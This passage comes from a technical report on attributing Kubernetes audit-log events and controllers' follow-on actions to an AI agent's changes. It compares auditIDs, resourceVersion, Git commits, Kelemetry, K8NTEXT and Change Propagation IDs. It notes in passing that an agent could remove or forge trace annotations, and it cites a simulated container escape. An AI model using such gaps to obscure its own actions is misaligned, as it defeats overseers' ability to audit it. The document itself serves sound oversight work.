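Even with a task ID, an engineer may want to match each audit event to a tool call, which is a single use of a tool, such as one shell command. The most direct link is the auditID from the response headers, which a tool server can save with the tool call. kubectl discards the headers by default but prints them when the agent adds `-v=8`. That setting also prints request and response bodies, which could put the contents of a Secret in the transcript.

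A client can also choose the ID by sending its own `Audit-ID` header, which the Kubernetes source code doesn't shorten. A comment in the older code hosted by Apache contains the question of whether ordinary clients should be able to do this, and they still can in the later version. kubectl has no option to set the header, but a tool server that builds its own requests could use the tool call's ID plus a counter, such as `call-0193-1` and `call-0193-2`. The values would be unique, and a search for `call-0193` would find every request from the call.

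If the tool server sets the ID in advance instead of reading it afterwards, it still has the ID when the connection fails before the response arrives. This also helps with `kubectl exec` sessions, where the client may receive only headers from the node's kubelet, without the API server's ID. However, a faulty tool server could send the same ID with every request, and a log store that removes duplicates by auditID might then delete real events.

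kubectl also has a grouping mechanism that looks ideal for this purpose. Kubernetes' *KEP-859* (2019) describes two headers that it sends by default. `Kubectl-Command` contains the subcommand, such as `kubectl apply`, without its arguments. `Kubectl-Session` contains a random ID that kubectl generates once and sends with every request from the same process, so the read and the patch behind `kubectl set image` would share it.

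The audit log contains neither kubectl header because the audit event has no field for them. The proposal requires no change to the API server, even though one of its stated goals was to help administrators trace logged requests back to kubectl commands. A gateway that decrypts traffic in front of the API server could record both headers. Setting `KUBECTL_COMMAND_HEADERS=false` in the client's environment turns them off, so a request without them may still have come from kubectl.

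Without a saved auditID, `resourceVersion` can link the agent's command to its audit event. If the agent adds `-o yaml` to the command, kubectl prints the updated Deployment, including its `resourceVersion`, 90417. If the patch is logged at the RequestResponse level, the event's response body contains the same number. That number identifies one write to checkout, unless a later request changed nothing and returned the same version.

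Otherwise, the investigator has to match audit log entries to the transcript by account, time, verb and object. This usually works for a single change to checkout, especially if the request body contains version 1.5. It works badly for an agent that reads the same Deployment every few seconds while waiting for a rollout. The transcript's timestamps also come from the agent's machine, whose clock may differ from the API server's by more than the gap between requests.

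Process records from inside the agent's Pod can narrow the search. An Elastic detection rule looks for a process that opens a service account's token or certificate file, followed within 60 seconds by an API request with the same Pod's name. The same method could link a kubectl process to the requests that followed it. But process records have gaps too. In Elastic's simulated attack, the attacker used `kubectl exec` to run `nsenter` and `chroot`, two tools for escaping a container. The process records contained only the harmless command that these tools started, while the audit log's `requestURI` contained the full command.

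### An agent that commits to Git

None of these methods identifies the agent if it never contacts the API server. Many teams use a deployment controller such as Argo CD, which reads manifests from a Git repository and applies them to the cluster. An agent can then move checkout to version 1.5 without a Kubernetes credential, by editing a file and committing it.

The audit event for the resulting patch has Argo CD's service account in `user` and Argo CD's Pod in `user.extra`. Both are correct, because Argo CD sent the request. A search for `fixer` finds nothing, and the event has no `impersonatedUser` field to connect the request to the agent.

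An investigator can use the commit to link a change made by Argo CD to the request behind it. Argo CD records the commit it last applied in the status of its Application object, so if the audit policy logs bodies for custom resources, an update to that object at about the same time as the change should contain the commit's ID. EKS logs Applications only at the Metadata level, so there the investigator would have to read the ID from Argo CD itself.

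The rest of the trail is in Git, where the same distinction between evidence and claims applies. Anyone can set a commit's author name to any value, as they can with a user agent. The hosting service's record of which account pushed the commit is stronger evidence, and so is a signature made with a key that only the agent has. If the agent pushes with Jane's Git credentials, the same problem arises as with the shared kubeconfig. A pull request can also record the purpose of the change and who approved it, which the audit event does not include.

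## Why controllers' follow-on actions carry no link to the first request

Kubernetes' own controllers don't record which API request they are reacting to, whereas Argo CD saves the ID of the commit it applied. The agent's patch to checkout is the triggering request, and the requests that controllers send because of it are follow-on actions. The audit log can contain all of these follow-on actions, but under usernames other than the agent's and with auditIDs unrelated to the patch's.

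### From the patch to the new Pods

A Deployment manages its Pods through ReplicaSets, objects that each keep a set number of identical Pods running. The Deployment controller creates a ReplicaSet for each version of the Deployment's Pod template, the part of the spec that describes the Pods. Checkout's three version 1.4 Pods belong to the ReplicaSet `checkout-7d9f`, and the agent's patch leads the controller to create a second, `checkout-5b8c`. Ehira, Kotani and Okabe (2024) break such a chain of changes into nine steps, from the Deployment to the running container, in *Distributed Tracing for Cascading Changes of Objects in the Kubernetes Control Plane*. The table shows the main requests for the first new Pod and the removal of an old one, with illustrative values.

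| Request | Username | Start of auditID |
|---|---|---|
| `patch` Deployment `checkout` | `system:serviceaccount:agents:fixer` | `5c1f7a52` |
| `create` ReplicaSet `checkout-5b8c` | `system:serviceaccount:kube-system:deployment-controller` | `e07b41d9` |
| `create` Pod `checkout-5b8c-m4wzt` | `system:serviceaccount:kube-system:replicaset-controller` | `2a96c3f0` |
| `create` on `pods/binding`, to assign a machine | `system:kube-scheduler` | `b83d175e` |
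| `patch` on `pods/status`, to report the Pod ready | `system:node:worker-1` | `47f2e86a` |
| `update` ReplicaSet `checkout-7d9f`, from 3 replicas to 2 | `system:serviceaccount:kube-system:deployment-controller` | `90c5da13` |
| `delete` one version 1.4 Pod | `system:serviceaccount:kube-system:replicaset-controller` | `d61b0f48` |

Built-in controllers appear under these usernames only if the controller manager was started with `--use-service-account-credentials`, which makes each controller use its own service account. Without that flag, they all appear as `system:kube-controller-manager`, and an investigator has to tell them apart by user agent.

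The chain repeats until all three Pods are new. According to Kubernetes' *Deployments*, a rollout by default keeps at least 75% of the desired Pods up and creates at most 25% extra. For three replicas, this rounds to at least three available Pods and at most four in total, so Kubernetes replaces them one at a time. Besides status reports, that takes at least 18 writes: one `create` and five `update` requests for the two ReplicaSets, three Pod creations, three bindings, and two `delete` requests for each old Pod, one from the ReplicaSet controller and one from the kubelet. In their test cluster, Franzil and colleagues counted an average of 16 secondary log lines for each new Deployment, many of a kind that other actions can also trigger.

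The request to create the new ReplicaSet is the closest follow-on action to the agent's patch. Its body includes this metadata:

```json
"metadata": {
  "name": "checkout-5b8c",
  "labels": { "app": "checkout", "pod-template-hash": "5b8c" },
  "annotations": { "deployment.kubernetes.io/revision": "5" },
  "ownerReferences": [{
    "apiVersion": "apps/v1",
    "kind": "Deployment",
    "name": "checkout",
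    "uid": "c2a9e6b4-08d1-4f3a-9b57-6e1d40f7a385",
    "controller": true,
    "blockOwnerDeletion": true
  }]
}
```

The owner reference identifies the Deployment by name and UID. The body doesn't contain `fixer` or the patch's auditID.

### How a controller's work starts

The Deployment controller keeps a watch open on the API server, which sends it a new copy of the `checkout` Deployment after every change. The copy sent after the agent's patch contains version 1.5 and a new `resourceVersion`, but no username or auditID, because the server writes those to the audit log and not to the object. The managed fields include the client's name, `kubectl-set`, but the controller doesn't copy it into its own requests.

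The controller keeps the copy in a local cache and puts only the Deployment's name and namespace in a queue. Many add-on controllers use the controller-runtime library, which works the same way. According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, the code that does the work receives a name and namespace but no information about the event that prompted it. If someone deletes a Pod, that code detects the deletion only by reading the cluster's state and finding the Pod missing.

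The queue holds each name once, no matter how many changes arrive before the controller processes it. The controller then acts only on the current state. In an example from the same documentation, the spec specifies five replicas and one Pod exists, so the controller creates four more.

Kubernetes' *API Conventions* calls this design "level-based". If one request changes a value from 2 to 5 and another changes it to 3, the system can go straight from 2 to 3. An "edge-based" system would respond to each change in turn. The level-based design leaves investigators without a causal record, but it makes the cluster more robust, because a controller that crashes or misses a notification can read the objects again and carry on.

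Kubernetes controllers never call each other, so they can't pass a request ID along in an HTTP header as web services usually can. As Ehira and colleagues explain, a controller receives an object's current state but not who changed it, so a tracing system has to infer the link to the first request or store an identifier in the objects.

### Merged and delayed reactions

Suppose version 1.5 needs more memory than version 1.4, and the new containers crash. The agent notices and raises the memory limit with a second patch. In a similar example in Kubebuilder's *What is a Controller*, the controller immediately abandons the first rollout and starts another with the new limit. If the second patch arrives before the controller has read the first, the controller never creates a ReplicaSet for the first patch alone, and the log shows two patches and one new ReplicaSet that results from both.

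The two patches can also come from different users. Kubernetes lets an engineer pause a Deployment's rollouts, make several changes and then resume. If the agent changes the image to version 1.5 while checkout is paused, its request succeeds but no new Pods appear. When Jane resumes the Deployment the next day, the controller creates one ReplicaSet with all the accumulated changes. An investigator who looked only at the request just before the rollout would find Jane's, even though the agent chose the version.

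A temporary value can matter too, even if it is gone by the time anyone looks. In describing Kelemetry, ByteDance's tracing system, Chan reports a rollout that lasted from 14:00 to 18:00. When engineers checked the Deployment's `minReadySeconds`, the time a new Pod must stay ready before Kubernetes counts it as available, it was 10. The trace showed that a component for managing several clusters had raised it to 3,600 during the rollout, and that it later returned to 10. The level-based design allows controllers to skip intermediate states, but an investigator can't assume that they did.

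Follow-on actions can also be late. If a namespace has reached its quota of Pods, the API server refuses the ReplicaSet controller's requests, and the controller retries at growing intervals. The missing Pod appears only after someone raises the quota or frees capacity. The log helps here because the failed attempts leave `create` events with status 403, and their request bodies contain the ReplicaSet's UID.

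A Pod may also need replacing weeks later because its machine has failed. The replacement runs version 1.5 because the agent's patch put that version in the template, but the new Pod was created that day because of the machine failure.

### What the remaining evidence proves

The objects and audit events still contain several fields that help connect a controller's request with the agent's patch.

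| Evidence | What it proves | What it only suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Owner reference | Which object this one belongs to | A change to the owner led to this object |
| Object UID | Two events concern the same object, not a later one with the same name | Nothing about cause |
| `observedGeneration` | The controller reported on that generation of the spec | The controller acted because of the latest change |
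| Revision annotation | The order of a Deployment's rollouts | Which request started a rollout |
| Template hash | Which ReplicaSet's template a Pod matches | The latest change to the template led to the Pod |
| `resourceVersion` in an update | Which copy of the object the sender had read | Something new in that copy prompted the update |
| Time | A later request can't have caused an earlier one | The earlier request caused the later one |

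The table may be wrong if someone has edited these fields by hand. Any client with permission to write to an object can usually change its labels, annotations and owner references, so the investigator should also check the username on the event that set them.

The response to the agent's patch has generation 8, so a later status update from the Deployment controller with `observedGeneration: 8` shows that the controller had processed a spec with version 1.5. If the value jumps from 7 to 9, the controller probably handled the agent's change together with the next one, though it may have acted on generation 8 and then failed to save its status.

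Some objects also have the `observedGeneration` field on their conditions, which are short status entries such as "Available". Kubernetes' *KEP-1623* gives the example of an object at generation 12 whose condition is out of date because it was set for generation 9. *KEP-5067* proposed adding the field to Pods' status to show which update to a Pod the status reflects.

The `resourceVersion` in the first status update after the patch can link the controller's work to the patch even more precisely. If the controller's request body contains 90417, the controller was working from the exact version of the Deployment that the agent's patch produced. The request to create the ReplicaSet has no field for the Deployment's `resourceVersion`, so the investigator has to infer that the two requests came from the same pass through the controller's code. The investigator can't safely compare the `resourceVersion`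 of a Deployment with that of a Pod to see which came first, because Kubernetes warns clients not to assume that these values have meaning across object types.

Generation and revision numbers are easy to confuse. Any change to the spec raises the generation, but only a change to the Pod template creates a revision. If the agent scales checkout from three replicas to five, the generation rises to 9 and the revision stays at 5.

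The template hash can lead an investigator to the wrong date. Suppose version 1.5 fails and Jane moves checkout back to version 1.4. The template now matches `checkout-7d9f` again, so the controller scales up that ReplicaSet instead of creating a third one. The new Pods belong to a ReplicaSet whose `create` event dates from the pipeline's deployment, perhaps weeks earlier. Kubernetes gives the ReplicaSet a new revision number and lists its old ones in a second annotation. To find Jane's request, the investigator must find the `update` that scaled up the ReplicaSet and then look for a change to the Deployment shortly before it.

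Kubernetes also copies the `kubernetes.io/change-cause` annotation from the Deployment to its revisions. The annotation is weak evidence of what caused a change, because it contains whatever text a client put there and `kubectl set image` doesn't update it by default. If the pipeline had written "release 1.4" in the annotation, the ReplicaSet for the agent's version 1.5 would have the same text.

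### Ownership is not causation

The owner reference on a new checkout Pod points to its ReplicaSet, and the ReplicaSet's owner reference points to the Deployment. This chain is the same whether the Pod exists because of the agent's patch, a deleted Pod or a failed machine.

Objects can also gain an owner after they are created. Suppose the agent copies a checkout Pod for debugging and keeps all its labels. According to Kubernetes' ReplicaSet documentation, a ReplicaSet immediately acquires any Pod that matches its selector and has no controller as its owner. The ReplicaSet now has four Pods but needs three, so its controller deletes one, probably the copy. The copy's owner reference suggests that the controller created it, but the `create` event lists `fixer` as the user. The `delete` event lists the controller as the user, although the agent's request led to the deletion.

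Sometimes a controller acts because of an object outside the ownership chain. For example, a DaemonSet runs a copy of a Pod on every machine. Kubebuilder describes how the DaemonSet controller watches Node objects, which represent the machines, and creates a Pod whenever a new Node appears. The new Node prompts the Pod's creation, but the Pod belongs to the DaemonSet, which may not have been changed in months.

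An agent can set off that reaction without changing either object. If it scales checkout beyond the cluster's capacity, a controller that manages machines may order another one from the cloud provider. When the machine joins the cluster, every matching DaemonSet gets a new Pod. The order goes to the provider's API, so it isn't in the Kubernetes audit log, and no ownership link connects the new machine to checkout.

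### Two requests and three new Pods

Chan gives an example in which the cause of an individual Pod is unclear. A user scales a ReplicaSet from three replicas to five, and meanwhile someone deletes one of the original three Pods. The ReplicaSet controller creates three new Pods, and Chan concludes that nobody can tell which one replaced the deleted Pod.

Suppose the agent did the scaling and Jane deleted the Pod. What the log can establish depends on when the controller counted the Pods.

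| | Controller counts after both requests | Controller counts after each request, scaling first |
|---|---|---|
| Existing Pods | 2 | 3, then 4 |
| Desired Pods | 5 | 5 both times |
| Pods created | 3 | 2, then 1 |

In the right-hand case, each Pod has an identifiable cause. The first two Pods came from the agent's request, and if their `create` events precede Jane's deletion, she can't have caused them. The third Pod came from her deletion. If the controller had reacted to the deletion before the scaling, it would have created the one Pod resulting from Jane's deletion first, then the two from the agent's request.

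In the left-hand case, the controller subtracts two from five and creates three interchangeable Pods. All three requests have the same owner and template, and the server generates random endings for the names. The investigator can still work out how each earlier request affected the total. Without the agent's scaling there would be one new Pod, and without Jane's deletion there would be two. But none of the three Pods is specifically the replacement for the one Jane deleted, so a more detailed log wouldn't help.

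When the controller needs several Pods, it first creates one to check that the request works, then two at once, then four, so a single pass that creates three Pods can look like two separate reactions. The ReplicaSet's status is better evidence, because the controller normally calculates it from the Pods it counted before creating more. A status update with two replicas just after the three creations would suggest a single pass, whereas updates with three and then four would suggest two passes.

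The ambiguity arises because the Pods are interchangeable. A StatefulSet, an object for applications such as databases, gives each Pod a fixed name. If someone deleted `db-1` while the agent scaled the set from three Pods to five, the new `db-1` would be the replacement, and `db-3` and `db-4` would come from the scaling.

For most investigations, the number of Pods matters more than which ones they are. If the agent's request was a mistake, it helps to know that the request added two Pods. Scaling back down would remove two, though not necessarily the same two.

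### Reactions without an ownership link

Deletions are hard to trace because the owner may be gone before the follow-on actions begin. Kubernetes deletes the owner first by default, as GoLinuxCloud's *Owner References and Garbage Collection in Kubernetes Operators* explains. The garbage collector, a controller that removes objects whose owners no longer exist, then finds the dependents by the owner's UID and deletes them. If the agent deletes the checkout Deployment, the log contains one deletion by `fixer` and several by the garbage collector's service account.

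An investigator can still link the controllers' actions to the agent's request if the audit policy logged request and response bodies. The response to the agent's `delete` normally includes the Deployment's UID. Earlier events for the ReplicaSets contain the same UID in their owner references, and the responses to the Pods' deletions contain the ReplicaSets' UIDs. Logs at the Metadata level don't include these links, and the investigator can't look them up in the cluster because the objects have been deleted.

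Deleting a whole namespace is harder to trace because the objects inside don't have owner references to it. Franzil and colleagues recorded 408 log lines from three namespace deletions. The investigator has to group such lines by namespace, time and the identity of the controller doing the cleanup.

An agent can also change a ReplicaSet's owner by recreating a Deployment. Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to a Deployment's selector, so an agent that needs a different one has to delete the Deployment and create another. If the agent deletes it with `--cascade=orphan`, the old Pods keep running, and the new Deployment can adopt their ReplicaSet if the new selector matches them. The ReplicaSet's `create` event still contains the old Deployment's UID, but the current ReplicaSet contains the new one.

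Autoscalers refer to their targets by name. The built-in autoscaler for Pods, the HorizontalPodAutoscaler, typically changes a Deployment's replica count when its Pods use too much or too little of a resource. If version 1.5 uses more processor time than version 1.4, the agent's patch could lead the autoscaler to add replicas an hour later. The autoscaler's status can include the measurement behind its decision, but not the reason the measurement rose, which could have been the new version or a busy afternoon in the shop.

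The autoscaler can also act in the middle of a rollout. In an example from Kubernetes, someone updates a Deployment with ten replicas to an image that the cluster can't find. The rollout stalls with eight Pods of the old version and five of the new. When the autoscaler raises the target to 15, the Deployment controller adds three replicas to the old ReplicaSet and two to the new one. The two extra broken Pods result from both the request that supplied the bad image and the request that raised the number of Pods.

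Other objects are connected only through labels. A Service gives a group of Pods a stable network address, and the control plane lists their current addresses in EndpointSlice objects. According to Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents*, these objects belong to the Service, which uses labels to keep track of them. The rollout of version 1.5 changes the addresses, so a controller updates the EndpointSlices. Their owner references point to the Service, not the Deployment the agent patched. Kubernetes also forbids owner references to an object in another namespace. An Argo CD Application in its own namespace can't own the Deployment it manages in the shop's namespace, so Argo CD has to use a label or annotation instead.

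The link may be hardest to find when one object refers to another only by name. Suppose checkout reads its environment variables from a ConfigMap called `shop-settings`, and the agent puts a wrong database address in it. The running Pods keep the old address, so nothing fails. Three days later, a machine fails and Kubernetes replaces one of the Pods. The new Pod starts with the wrong address and crashes. It has the same owner, template hash and revision as the healthy Pods, because the template refers to the ConfigMap only by name, and the agent didn't change the name.

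## Methods for reconnecting follow-on actions with their cause

Controllers don't record what prompted their requests, so an investigator has to infer from other evidence which requests followed from the agent's patch. The simplest way is to join audit events through the objects they concern. Researchers have also trained a model to recognise events that belong together, and have modified controllers to pass on an identifier.

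### Following owner references by hand

For a single rollout, a search of the log is often enough. The response to the agent's patch contains the Deployment's UID, and the request that creates a ReplicaSet has the same UID in its owner reference. This command finds those requests in a log file:

```
jq -c 'select(.verb == "create" and .objectRef.resource == "replicasets")
  | select(any(.requestObject.metadata.ownerReferences[]?;
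      .uid == "c2a9e6b4-08d1-4f3a-9b57-6e1d40f7a385"))
  | [.requestReceivedTimestamp, .user.username,
     .responseObject.metadata.name,
     .responseObject.metadata.uid]' audit.log
```

The last value in each result is the ReplicaSet's own UID. A second search finds the Pods, using `pods` in place of `replicasets` and this UID in place of the old one. Both searches require audit logs that include request and response bodies.

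The first search returns every ReplicaSet in the log that the controller created for checkout. The relevant one is the first created after the patch, and its template should contain version 1.5. A matching image is better evidence than timing alone, because another change to checkout at about the same time would probably have produced a different template. The search misses a rollout that reuses an old ReplicaSet, because the controller then sends an `update` instead of a `create`.

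### Kelemetry's tree of objects

ByteDance's Kelemetry, an open-source tool, does this joining automatically for whole clusters. Its display is modeled on distributed tracing, a technique for following one request through several programs. Each program records a span, an operation with a start and end time. If one program calls another, the second program's span is nested inside the first's, and together the spans make up a trace.

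Controllers don't call each other, so there is no single request to follow. As Chan explains, Kelemetry creates a span for each object instead. Every audit event about the object becomes a smaller span inside it, and so does every Kubernetes Event object, such as a report that the scheduler couldn't find a machine with enough memory. Kelemetry then places each object inside its owner. Part of the checkout rollout might look like this:

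```
Deployment checkout
├─ patch, by fixer
├─ ReplicaSet checkout-5b8c
│  ├─ create, by deployment-controller
│  └─ Pod checkout-5b8c-m4wzt
│     ├─ create, by replicaset-controller
│     ├─ binding, by kube-scheduler
│     └─ status patch, by worker-1
└─ ReplicaSet checkout-7d9f
   └─ update from 3 replicas to 2, by deployment-controller
```

The tree shows which objects own which, along with a timeline of events. Chan fairly describes the order of events as "often consistent with the causal relationship", but Kelemetry doesn't identify which request caused which. If Jane had changed checkout's memory limit a minute before the agent changed the image, both patches would appear side by side under the Deployment, and a reader would still have to work out which one led to the new ReplicaSet.

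Most trace stores are designed for requests that last a few seconds, but a Deployment can last for years. Kelemetry therefore starts a new trace for each object every half hour. For example, the agent's patch at 10:15 goes into the trace for 10:00 to 10:30. A rollout that began at 10:28 would appear to end at 10:30 if the traces stayed separate. To prevent this, Kelemetry merges them when someone searches and shows the events within the chosen time range. A reaction that comes three days later appears only if the range includes it.

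To keep each object to one span per half hour, Kelemetry stores the span's ID under a key that includes the cluster, resource type, namespace, object name and time. Chan's list of the key's fields doesn't include the UID. If an agent deleted a Deployment and created another with the same name ten minutes later, the two would apparently share a span, so it is worth checking the UIDs in the audit events.

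### How Kelemetry adds a diff to each audit event

An audit event for a patch contains the object's new state but not its old one. Kelemetry fills this gap with a controller of its own, which watches objects and compares each new version with the one before. For the change to checkout, with an illustrative earlier `resourceVersion`, it works like this:

1. The agent's patch moves checkout from `resourceVersion` 90388 to 90417.
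2. Kelemetry's controller receives the new version, finds that the image changed from 1.4 to 1.5, and stores that difference with the number 90417.
3. The audit event arrives with 90417 in its response body.
4. Kelemetry matches the two numbers and attaches the difference to the event.

This link is much more reliable than one based on ownership or time, because each write to checkout produces a new `resourceVersion`. However, it connects the agent's request only with its direct effect, not with what controllers did next. The stored differences also preserve earlier values that the audit log may lack.

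The match works only if the log includes response bodies and Kelemetry was watching when the change happened. Several copies of Kelemetry can watch the same cluster, so a restart of one doesn't leave a gap. Requests that change nothing may be a problem. If Jane sent a patch that set the image to 1.5 again, the response would also contain resource version 90417, and Kelemetry could attach the agent's change to her request. The audit events would show which request came first.

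Kelemetry also uses `resourceVersion` to link conflicting requests. Suppose the pipeline reads checkout at version 90388, the agent patches it, and the pipeline then sends an update based on its old copy. The server rejects the update with status 409. Kelemetry finds the request that replaced version 90388 and groups it with the rejected update, so a reviewer can see that the agent's patch made the pipeline's update fail. This is one of the few cases in which a reviewer can prove from the records that one request affected another.

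The absence of an expected request can be useful evidence. In a case Chan describes, a Deployment with one replica kept creating new Pods. The trace showed that the ReplicaSet controller had successfully created each Pod but had not updated the ReplicaSet's status or touched the Pods again. The controller's local cache probably no longer matched the API server. An engineer who checked only the latest request to change the Deployment would have missed this.

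ByteDance's own installation of Kelemetry creates 8 billion spans a day, not counting the spans for objects, so the method works on very large clusters. Kelemetry can receive events directly from the API server's webhook backend on a self-managed cluster, but on a managed service it needs a plugin that reads the provider's log.

It is less clear whether Kelemetry is still maintained. Ecosyste.ms' *kubewharf/kelemetry*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software, records that ByteDance's developers created the repository in March 2023 and that it last changed on 19 March 2024. The entry dates from 2024, so it may miss later changes. Before relying on Kelemetry for investigations, a team should check the repository's recent history and test the tool with its own version of Kubernetes.

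### K8NTEXT's contexts and labels

Some follow-on actions can't be traced to their cause through owner references. When a namespace is created, for example, one controller adds a default service account and another publishes a certificate there, but neither object has an owner reference to the namespace. Franzil and colleagues built K8NTEXT, a system that learns patterns like this from examples.

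K8NTEXT tries to sort the log into contexts. A context is a set of audit events made up of one triggering event and events it caused directly or indirectly, and it should span as short a time as possible. The triggering event needn't come first, because kubectl often reads objects before it changes anything. Unrelated events may also fall within the same period.

The work has two stages. In the first, a model gives each log line a label, which describes the type of action that set it off. The label has five parts:

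- the resource type
- the subresource, if any
- the verb
- whether the object belongs to a namespace
- whether the action concerned one object or several

Each log line's label describes the action that triggered it. When the ReplicaSet controller creates a Pod during checkout's rollout, the correct label is "patch one Deployment in a namespace". If the agent had created the same Pod directly, the correct label would be "create one Pod in a namespace". The model has to tell the two cases apart using the details of the line and the lines around it.

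K8NTEXT reads the log in overlapping windows of 60 consecutive lines and uses 39 fields from each line, including the verb, the user's groups, the user agent, the status code and any owner references. It processes each window both forwards and backwards because a follow-on action can appear far from its trigger or even before it. A line can appear in up to 60 windows, and K8NTEXT keeps the label that the model predicts most often for that line.

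Labels alone don't separate two actions of the same type. If fixer patches checkout while Jane patches another Deployment, the lines from both rollouts should have the same label. In the second stage, K8NTEXT divides these lines with fixed rules. It groups lines with the same `objectRef`, then uses fields that connect one object with another, such as owner references, the link between a storage volume and the claim on it, and the object a Kubernetes Event is about.

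Some lines have no such field. If the number of these lines equals or is a multiple of the number of triggering events, K8NTEXT assigns them in order, the first line to the first context and the second to the second. Franzil and colleagues illustrate this with two users who run `kubectl describe` on the same Deployment. Misattributing a read usually does little harm, but misattributing a write could make the agent appear responsible for Jane's change.

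### What K8NTEXT's scores measure

To train and test the model, Franzil and colleagues ran 1,155 actions of 238 types on a three-node cluster and labelled the resulting 18,478 log lines by hand. The actions included failed rollouts and creating objects at the same time. The number of lines per action varied widely, with a namespace deletion producing on average more than eight times as many as a new Deployment.

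The main result is an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of lines given a label that belong to it, and recall, the share of lines belonging to a label that the model finds. The paper averages the scores for all labels equally, so rare actions count as much as common ones. The score rose from 0.81 with a window of 5 lines to 0.93 with 10 and 0.98 with 60. Busier clusters may need longer windows, since more unrelated lines will come between a trigger and its effects.

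These scores apply only to the first stage, and none of the reported scores measures how often a line is assigned to the right request. In the example of fixer and Jane, the model could get a perfect score by labeling every line correctly as "patch one Deployment", and K8NTEXT could still assign some of Jane's lines to fixer in the second stage. The paper also reports that more than half the labels group five or more lines together, but that measures how much K8NTEXT condenses the log, and incorrect groups could condense it just as much.

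A second, harder test divided the log into ten consecutive parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the one left out. The model labelled 97% of lines correctly on the best part, but only 65% to 70% on the last, which consisted largely of custom resources and other rarely used types. These figures are plain accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the F1 scores, but they are probably a better guide to how the model would perform on an unfamiliar cluster. The windows overlap, so if the main test split them at random, many test lines would also have appeared in the training data.

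K8NTEXT accepts events about custom resources but doesn't build contexts from them. This is a drawback for teams that use agents with tools such as Argo CD, whose Applications are custom resources. The training data also covers only 238 of the 1,356 types of action that the paper counts in the Kubernetes API.

K8NTEXT defines a context by a single triggering event, but one new ReplicaSet can result from two patches. K8NTEXT then has to put the ReplicaSet in the context of one patch, which leaves out the other patch as a cause.

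K8NTEXT's developers also trained it on unfiltered logs. The policy shown earlier drops heartbeats and some response bodies, so a team using that policy would need to test the model again and perhaps retrain it. Speed is less of a concern, since with a window of 60 lines the model takes about a millisecond per line on the paper's test machine, or about 1,000 lines a second. That is enough for a cluster that produces 200 events a second, but one that produces 5,000 would need shorter windows or several copies of the model.

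K8NTEXT can remove the control plane's activity from the stored log, which reduced the test data from 64 MB to 186 KB. Most of the removed entries are follow-on actions, so a team that used this feature carelessly could destroy evidence. The shorter log may be convenient for browsing, but an investigator will want the original.

K8NTEXT therefore seems best suited to reducing noise, such as the hundreds of warnings from the Prometheus installation. Its query tool helps because a search for fixer's actions returns whole contexts, not just the lines that name fixer. The contexts are a reasonable place to start, but an investigator should confirm any important link by checking UIDs and the contents of the objects.

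### Change Propagation IDs

Ehira and colleagues changed the controllers instead of analysing their output. Their system stores a random identifier, called a Change Propagation ID (CPID), in an annotation on each object. When a user runs the system's modified kubectl with a tracing flag, it creates a new CPID, writes it on the object and shows it to the user.

When a controller creates one object because of another, it copies the ID from the existing object to the new one. If an agent creates a Deployment with the ID A, the Deployment controller copies A to the ReplicaSet, and the ReplicaSet controller copies it to the Pods.

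Copying isn't enough when one object reflects several changes. This example, adapted from the paper, involves a Service that Jane creates for the agent's new Deployment:

| Change | ID on the objects |
|---|---|
| The agent creates a Deployment, and controllers create its ReplicaSet and Pod | A |
| Jane creates a Service, and a controller creates an empty list of addresses for it | B |
| A controller adds the Pod's address to the list | C on the list, because A and B have merged |

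Before the last step, the list has the ID B and the Pod has the ID A. Keeping both would make the annotation grow with every change, so the controller creates a new ID, C, and sends a separate trace server a record that A and B led to C. The server combines these records into a merge graph:

```
A ──┐
    ├──> C
B ──┘
```

To find the results of the agent's change, the server follows the arrows from A and returns A and C. It doesn't return B, so Jane's creation of the Service doesn't appear as a result of the agent's work. Following the arrows backwards from C returns both A and B as origins.

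Ehira and colleagues considered a lower-overhead design that would have reused B on the list instead of creating C. A search for the agent's change would then have led to B and, through it, to everything Jane had done before the two changes merged. Timestamps could remove some of those false results, but not after several merges.

The merge graph handles combined changes better than K8NTEXT does. If the agent and Jane both patch checkout before the controller reacts, the new ReplicaSet's ID can lead back to both patches. But the graph can include too much. Patching an existing Deployment merges the new ID with the one already there, so a Pod created today could lead back to every traced change in the Deployment's history. The graph shows which changes had reached the objects the controller used, but not which of them made the controller act.

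Frequent merges would also send too many records to the trace server. Each object therefore keeps a short list of recent earlier IDs, which lets a controller detect that one ID already includes another and skip the merge. In a test with repeated scaling, a list of five earlier IDs cut the number of records to about 25% of the number without a list, and a list of ten cut it to 8%.

Because the IDs are in annotations, they would also appear in the audit log wherever the audit policy records request or response bodies. An investigator could look up the IDs that descend from the agent's change and search the log for them, without comparing times or owner references.

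### The cost and blind spots of CPIDs

Ehira and colleagues measured the slowdown on a small test cluster in a virtual machine. They created a Deployment with 10 Pods, then scaled it to 20, 30, 40 and 50, waiting each time until all the Pods were ready. Averaged over ten runs, the whole sequence took 32.09 seconds with the original software and 73.84 seconds with the modified version, or about 8 seconds more for each of the five steps.

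The paper calls this acceptable because the system can help engineers find bugs that delay changes by several minutes, and says better code should reduce the overhead. That is reasonable for a prototype, but the overhead would be hard to accept in production, where rollouts and scaling would take more than twice as long. The paper begins its argument for tracing by saying that slow scaling harms an application's users, and the overhead would cause that problem for an online shop that needs more Pods during a rush.

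Deletions are a more basic limitation. When someone deletes an object, the ID on it disappears too, so a controller that reacts to the absence has nothing to copy. This could produce a wrong link, which is worse than a missing one. If Jane deleted a checkout Pod, the replacement would presumably inherit the ID on its ReplicaSet, which leads back to the agent's patch. The graph would then connect the new Pod to the agent and omit Jane.

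The method also depends on modified software. The prototype covers kubectl, the Deployment controller, the ReplicaSet controller and the scheduler. A controller that hasn't been adapted leaves an object's existing ID in place, so older links remain but the latest change isn't connected. Most clusters run add-ons from many developers, and customers of a managed service generally can't replace its built-in controllers.

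A CPID is weaker evidence than an audit event because anyone who can edit an object's annotations can remove the ID or copy in another one. The agent in the example has permission to patch checkout, so it could do this. Ehira and colleagues warn that a faulty or malicious controller could send false merge records that join unrelated changes. If the trace server is down, it can miss real merges, which breaks the chain there.

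### Why API server tracing stops too early

Kubernetes' built-in tracing follows a request only while the API server is handling it. Under the feature's design proposal, *KEP-647*, the server creates a span for each traced request and for the requests it sends to other programs along the way. A trace of the agent's patch could show how long the server waited for the image-mirror webhook and for etcd. The Deployment controller's later request to create a ReplicaSet starts a separate trace.

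The developers knew about this gap. The proposal they provisionally accepted in January 2020 included tracing in controllers, but in May they limited it to the API server. The final text lists controller tracing as a non-goal. When the Kubernetes project announced the feature, it said it chose the API server partly because the server handles a request by sending further requests, which is the pattern ordinary tracing was designed for.

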